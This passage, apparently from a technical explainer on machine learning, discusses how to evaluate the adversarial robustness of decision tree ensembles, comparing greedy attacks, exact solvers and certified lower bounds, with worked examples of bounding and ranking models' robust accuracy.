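The ROCT paper also identifies a problem that an exact attack does not solve, which is that at some radii no model can beat always predicting the more common class. If two points of different classes are so close that an adversary can move both to the same place, no model can classify both correctly under attack. The largest number of such pairs that share no points therefore sets a ceiling on any model's robust accuracy. For the blood-transfusion data at ε = 0.1, the ceiling is no higher than the score from always predicting the more common class. In the 2020 comparison, ordinary training, the four-case method and GROOT all scored 76.9% on this dataset, and no better method could have scored higher at that radius. Vos and Verwer recommend choosing radii at which the ceiling leaves room for models to differ.

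### Testing a defence with its own approximation

A defence needs a test that does not depend on the approximation used to train it. Training compares thousands of possible splits and keeps those with the highest approximate scores. Some of these splits are robust, but others score well because the approximation missed their worst case, like the split above with a supposed gain of 0.08. Training therefore tends to favour splits whose robustness the approximation overestimates. A test that uses the same approximation would miss those worst cases again. An undefended model's splits were not chosen this way, so the test would probably overestimate robustness more for the defended model and exaggerate the improvement.

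Comparisons between models also depend on the distance measure the attack uses. While training their boosted model, Kantchelian and colleagues added digits altered by a fast approximate attack that minimised the number of changed pixels (ℓ0). According to Chen and colleagues, this made the model more robust than the ordinary model under ℓ0 but noticeably less robust under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A test with the training attack alone would have shown only the gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method failed under the other distances because boosting never revises its early trees, which were trained before the altered digits were added.

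Training on a certificate, as Andriushchenko and Hein do, is safer in this respect because the reported figure remains a valid guarantee no matter how heavily the model is optimized for the bound.

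## When a greedy attack is an adequate stand-in

A greedy attack can stand in for an exact one if there is separate proof that no better attack exists. Sometimes the proof follows from the size of the budget or the structure of the model and needs no extra computation. Otherwise, it requires a certificate or an exact solver, but only for the inputs that the greedy attack failed to break.

### Where greedy search is exact

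If the adversary can change only one feature, a greedy attack that tries every change to every feature is an exhaustive search, so it finds the worst change. For a numerical feature, it has to try one value from each interval between the model's thresholds.

This first step also helps with larger budgets. If it doesn't flip the prediction, no single change does, and r* under ℓ0 is at least 2. A greedy attack that flips the prediction with its second change has therefore found the exact distance. It can be wrong only when it needs three or more changes or finds no flip at all. For the smoothed three-feature tree, greedy search needed three changes and r* was 2. Trying every pair of features would settle such cases. With 1,024 yes/no features, there are 523,776 pairs per input, which is feasible to check for a small model.

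Greedy search is also exact when it reaches an output that no attack could beat. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the single changes that took the molecule tree's scores to 0 or 1 were the worst possible. A tree's lowest leaf value is often a more useful lower bound than 0, because the tree can't return anything lower, with or without smoothing. If a search stops above that value, its result might still be exact, but this check can't confirm it. On the ordinary three-feature tree, for example, greedy search stopped at 0.6, above the lowest leaf value of 0.

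In the remaining case, each change lowers the model's output by a fixed amount, whatever else the adversary changes. Greedy search picks the r changes with the largest effects, and because the effects add up, no other r changes can lower the output more. This is true of ensembles of one-split trees when the budget limits how many features the adversary can change.

In deeper trees, the effects of changing two features add up if no path tests both of them, because each leaf's contribution depends only on the tests along its own path. In the smoothed example, x2 and x3 are tested on different branches. Changing x2 lowers the output by 0.144, changing x3 lowers it by 0.12, and changing both lowers it by 0.264, the sum of the two. But the root tests x1, so x1 shares a path with each of them, and this reasoning does not apply to the whole tree.

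Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that some gradient-based attacks on text treat the effects of separate word changes as additive. These attacks replace the classifier with a linear approximation, for which picking the changes with the largest effects gives the exact optimum. The attack can still work poorly on the real classifier, because the approximation is accurate only for very small changes and swapping a word is often a large one.

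### The guarantee under diminishing returns

Greedy search has a weaker guarantee if each change helps the adversary less as other changes accumulate. Let F(S) be the largest fall in the model's output that the adversary can cause by changing some or all of the features in a set S. F is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, if adding a feature v to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

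F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B) whenever B contains A but not v

Greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible fall when the only limit on the adversary is the number of features and F meets three conditions: it is zero for the empty set, never decreases when features are added, and is submodular. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017) set out these requirements in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* and credit the result to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978).

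To prove the guarantee, suppose that at some step greedy search is short of the best possible fall by D. Adding all r features of the best set would make up at least D. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from those features add up to at least their joint gain, so one of them must gain at least D/r on its own. Greedy search picks a feature that gains at least that much, so the shortfall becomes at most (1 − 1/r) × D. After r steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/r)^r of the best possible fall. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 100% of the best possible fall for one change, 75% for two and 70% for three, and this guaranteed share approaches 63% as r grows.

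Lei and colleagues define F by changes to "some or all" of the features in S, so F never decreases as S grows. Without those words, F would decrease in the smoothed example, where changing x1 after x2 raises the output. But computing F exactly can require trying every subset of S.

Trees can easily violate diminishing returns. In the smoothed example, changing x3 lowers the output by 0.12 on its own and by 0.48 after x1 has changed. The tree tests x3 only on noisy copies that go right at the root. Changing x1 raises their share from 20% to 80%, so changing x3 has four times the effect. The same can happen wherever reaching a harmful leaf requires two changes on one path. Returns diminish when either of two changes is enough to reach a harmful leaf, because the second then adds little.

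The example also falls short of the guarantee that greedy search with two changes achieves at least 75% of the largest possible fall. It achieves 0.264 out of 0.504, or 52%. Anyone relying on the guarantee would conclude that the largest possible fall is at most 0.264 ÷ 0.75 = 0.352 and that the output stays at or above 0.48, but the exact attack lowers it to 0.328.

Bian and colleagues extend the guarantee to functions that are not submodular. Their submodularity ratio γ compares the sum of several features' separate gains with their joint gain, and takes the worst case over all sets. It is 1 for a submodular function and lower when features help each other. Their curvature α measures how far a feature's gain can shrink once others are available, from 0 for no shrinkage to 1 if the gain can vanish. Greedy search achieves at least this share of the best result:

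(1/α) × (1 − e^(−αγ))

When γ = 1, this is the 63% guarantee at α = 1. As α approaches 0, the effects become additive and the share approaches 100%.

In the smoothed example, changing x1 alone gains 0.024, changing x3 alone gains 0.12, and changing both gains 0.504, so γ is 0.144 ÷ 0.504, or about 0.29. The curvature is 1, because x1 adds nothing once x2 is available. With these values, the sharper bound for exactly two changes guarantees only 27% of the optimal gain. On the same tree without smoothing, changing x1 or x3 alone gains nothing and changing both gains 0.9, so γ is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing.

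Calculating γ this way means comparing every set of features with every other, which on a large model would take far more work than the exact attack. It is more practical to prove a limit on γ for a whole class of models. Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified neural networks that classify text, but their proofs don't cover trees, so the 63% figure is an unproven assumption for tree ensembles.

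### Narrowing the range from both sides

Large ensembles rarely meet any of these conditions, so a tester needs to check the greedy attack's failures in another way. Robust accuracy at a fixed radius requires only a yes or no for each input, and a cheap method can often provide it:

1. Remove the inputs that the model misclassifies.
2. Run the greedy attack on the rest. Every success within the radius proves that an input is vulnerable.
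3. Run a method that computes lower bounds on the survivors. Every input with a certified radius at least as large as the chosen one is robust.
4. Give the undecided inputs to an exact solver, with a time limit.
5. If some are still undecided, report a range.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 inputs, the model classifies 900 correctly. The greedy attack breaks 300 of these, and the lower-bound method certifies 520 of the remaining 600, leaving 80 undecided. Robust accuracy is therefore between 52%, if all 80 are vulnerable, and 60%, if all are robust. Running only the greedy attack would give 60%, and running only the lower-bound method would give 52%, with no way to tell how far off either figure might be.

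If the solver then settles 60 of the 80 and finds 45 robust and 15 vulnerable, the range narrows to 56.5% to 58.5%. At ten minutes per input, the average for the covtype model, 80 exact attacks would take about 13 hours, compared with 150 hours for all 900. The time saved may be smaller because the undecided inputs are probably harder than average.

Cascioli and colleagues use a similar procedure without the certificate. They run a restricted search first, then a full search if the restricted one fails. In the earlier version of their paper, the full search had to run on 8% of inputs for boosted models and 22% for random forests. Each search returns an altered input, a proof that none exists, or a timeout. A timeout has to count as undecided, because treating it as "no attack found" would count inputs as robust when the solver had proved nothing about them. Timeouts can be common. On six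 of their ten datasets, the exact attack on random forests reached an overall limit of six hours before it had attempted all 10,000 inputs.

The same method also brackets average distances. On the ordinary breast-cancer ensemble, the average certificate is 0.220 and the greedy Leaf Tuple attack gives 0.235, which shows without an exact solver that the greedy figure is at most 7% too high. On MNIST, the certificate is 0.011 and the greedy figure is 0.029, so the greedy figure could be up to 164% too high.

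### When two ranges allow a ranking

One model is more robust than another on a test set if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. Suppose Model A is the one with a range of 52% to 60%:

| Model | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Comparison with Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 60% | |
| B | 44% | 50% | A is more robust |
| C | 57% | 64% | undecided |

Model C scores higher than Model A on both the certificate and the greedy attack, but this doesn't prove that it is more robust, because Model A's true robust accuracy could be 60% and Model C's 57%.

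The solver may not have to decide every input to rank the models. If it finds that 31 of Model A's 80 undecided inputs are vulnerable, Model A's highest possible figure falls to 56.9%, which is below Model C's lowest, so the other 49 inputs can't change their order.

These ranges describe only the 1,000 inputs in the test. A claim about new inputs must also allow for sampling error, which is about three percentage points in either direction for a test of this size. Model A's two-point lead over Model B is therefore certain on the test set but might not hold on new inputs.

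A ranking also holds only at the radius where the tester measured it. Recent guidance for neural networks recommends reporting robust accuracy at many radii. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that changing the radius reordered nearly every defence in a standard benchmark. On one set of photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2. For trees, testing at many radii takes less computation because some results carry over from one radius to the next. An input that an attack breaks at one radius is vulnerable at every larger one, and an input certified at one radius is robust at every smaller one.

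Scionis and colleagues also recommend running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each input, which can only improve the estimate. They then score each attack by how close it comes to the best result of the pool, which is a weaker test than comparing it with the exact distance. On the ordinary MNIST ensemble, the Leaf Tuple attack would look strong in a pool with the four other approximate attacks because its average distance is about half that of the next best, but that distance is still twice the exact one.

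Attack settings also belong in the report. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness evaluations are particularly sensitive to how researchers configure and implement the attack. For a greedy attack on trees, the relevant settings include the steps it can take, the number of starting points and the stopping rule.

### Solving a random sample exactly

When the solver is too slow to run on every undecided input, a tester can solve a random sample and estimate the rest. Suppose the solver runs on 20 of the 80 undecided inputs and finds 8 vulnerable. If the same share holds for all 80, 32 are vulnerable and 48 are robust, so robust accuracy is about 56.8%. The margin of error is roughly 1.5 percentage points at the usual 95% level. The guaranteed range is wider, from 53.2% to 59.2%, because 60 inputs remain unsolved.

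Sampling from the undecided inputs is more efficient than sampling from everything that survived the greedy attack. If a tester without a certificate ran the exact attack on 100 of the 600 survivors and found 12 vulnerable, the margin would be about 3.5 points, despite five times as many exact attacks. The certificate has already settled 520 of those survivors, so running the exact attack on them adds no information.

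The sample has to be random, and the solver has to finish on all of it. If a tester keeps only the inputs that the solver settles quickly, the sample will contain too many easy ones, and these may be more or less robust than the others. Both attacks should also run on the same sample, which they did not in some of the published tables.

Cascioli and colleagues build such a check into their method. They run the restricted search on batches of 100 inputs, use the full search to count how many vulnerable inputs it missed, and allow more features to change if the count is above 15. Passing this test gives 90% confidence that the true miss rate is below 25%. In the earlier version of the paper, the measured miss rate averaged 6.4% and never exceeded 11.8%. The 25% bound is much looser because 100 inputs are too few to rule out a rate well above the measured one.

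A correction factor estimated on one model may be badly wrong for another. For ℓ∞ on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues measured an error factor of 2.07 on the ordinary ensemble. Dividing the robustly trained model's greedy distance of 0.290 by 2.07 gives 0.140, about half the true value of 0.270. Applying the same correction to both models also wouldn't make the measured benefit of robust training any more accurate, because the correction cancels out of the ratio of their distances.

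To correct robust accuracy, the tester has to estimate, separately for each radius, what share of the inputs that survive the greedy attack are actually vulnerable. An average correction to the distances isn't enough, even on the right model. If the tester knows only that greedy distances are 20% too long on average, they can't tell which inputs have a true distance within the radius.

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, a different calibration did not carry over from one ordinary random forest to another trained for the same task. For each of six datasets, the paper set the radius so that attacks would succeed on about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary random forest classified correctly. It then trained new ordinary forests, with settings chosen for both accuracy and robustness, and attacked them at that radius. Median accuracy fell only from 85% to 84% on census data,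 but it fell from 77% to 10% on payment-fraud data, a success rate of 87% against the target of about 10%.

### Matching the method to the claim

The same greedy result can be conclusive for one claim and useless for another:

| Claim | Is a greedy attack enough? |
|---|---|
| The model has a weakness within the radius | Yes, if the attack succeeds |
| Robust accuracy is at most 60% | Yes |
| Robust accuracy is at least 52% | No, this takes certificates or exact attacks |
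| Model A is more robust than Model B | Only for B; A needs a certificate or an exact attack |
| The distance is exactly r* | Only if it equals a proven lower bound |

Greedy attacks are therefore well suited to rejecting models. If an application requires 70% robust accuracy and a greedy attack leaves a model with 60%, the model fails, and a stronger attack could only lower the figure. A model that scores 75% is a reasonable candidate for slower tests, which could still show that its robust accuracy is below 70%. Using greedy scores to choose the best of several candidates is riskier, because the winner may be the model on which the attack works worst.

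This matters most when researchers tune a training method, since they may have to test hundreds of versions of a model. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* timed verification with the exact integer program, run in the open-source solver SCIP on one processor core. Random forests trained with GROOT or the four-case method took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. If a forest takes three seconds to train and 100 times as long to verify, trying 200 settings takes ten minutes of training and almost 17 hours of verification.

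Slow training did not necessarily mean slow verification. The provably robust boosted models of Andriushchenko and Hein took about ten times longer to train than to verify. Conversely, a method that trains quickly may lose its advantage once the time for the exact attack is included.

To limit the computation needed for tuning, the researchers ran the exact attack only on the validation set, a small part of the data. The heuristic method of Zhang and colleagues had given inconsistent results in preliminary tests. For tuning, they suggest using approximate verification, such as the lower bounds of Chen and colleagues, or testing weaker candidates on fewer inputs. Such bounds can also favour the wrong candidate, because they may be looser on some models than on others, but the bound for the chosen model is still guaranteed to hold.

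A greedy attack could also distort the choice of radius without anyone noticing. The study uses the exact attack to find the radius at which 10% of the correctly classified inputs are vulnerable. If a greedy attack overstated every distance by a factor of two, the same procedure would choose a radius twice as large, and every later comparison would use the wrong radius, even with an exact attack. The study found that the radius can be estimated by running the exact attack on a forest with about a tenth as many trees, which cut solving time by a factor of between 10 and more than 1,000. Once there were enough trees, adding more had little effect on the chosen radius, but changing their depth often changed it, so the smaller forest should be about as deep as the final one.
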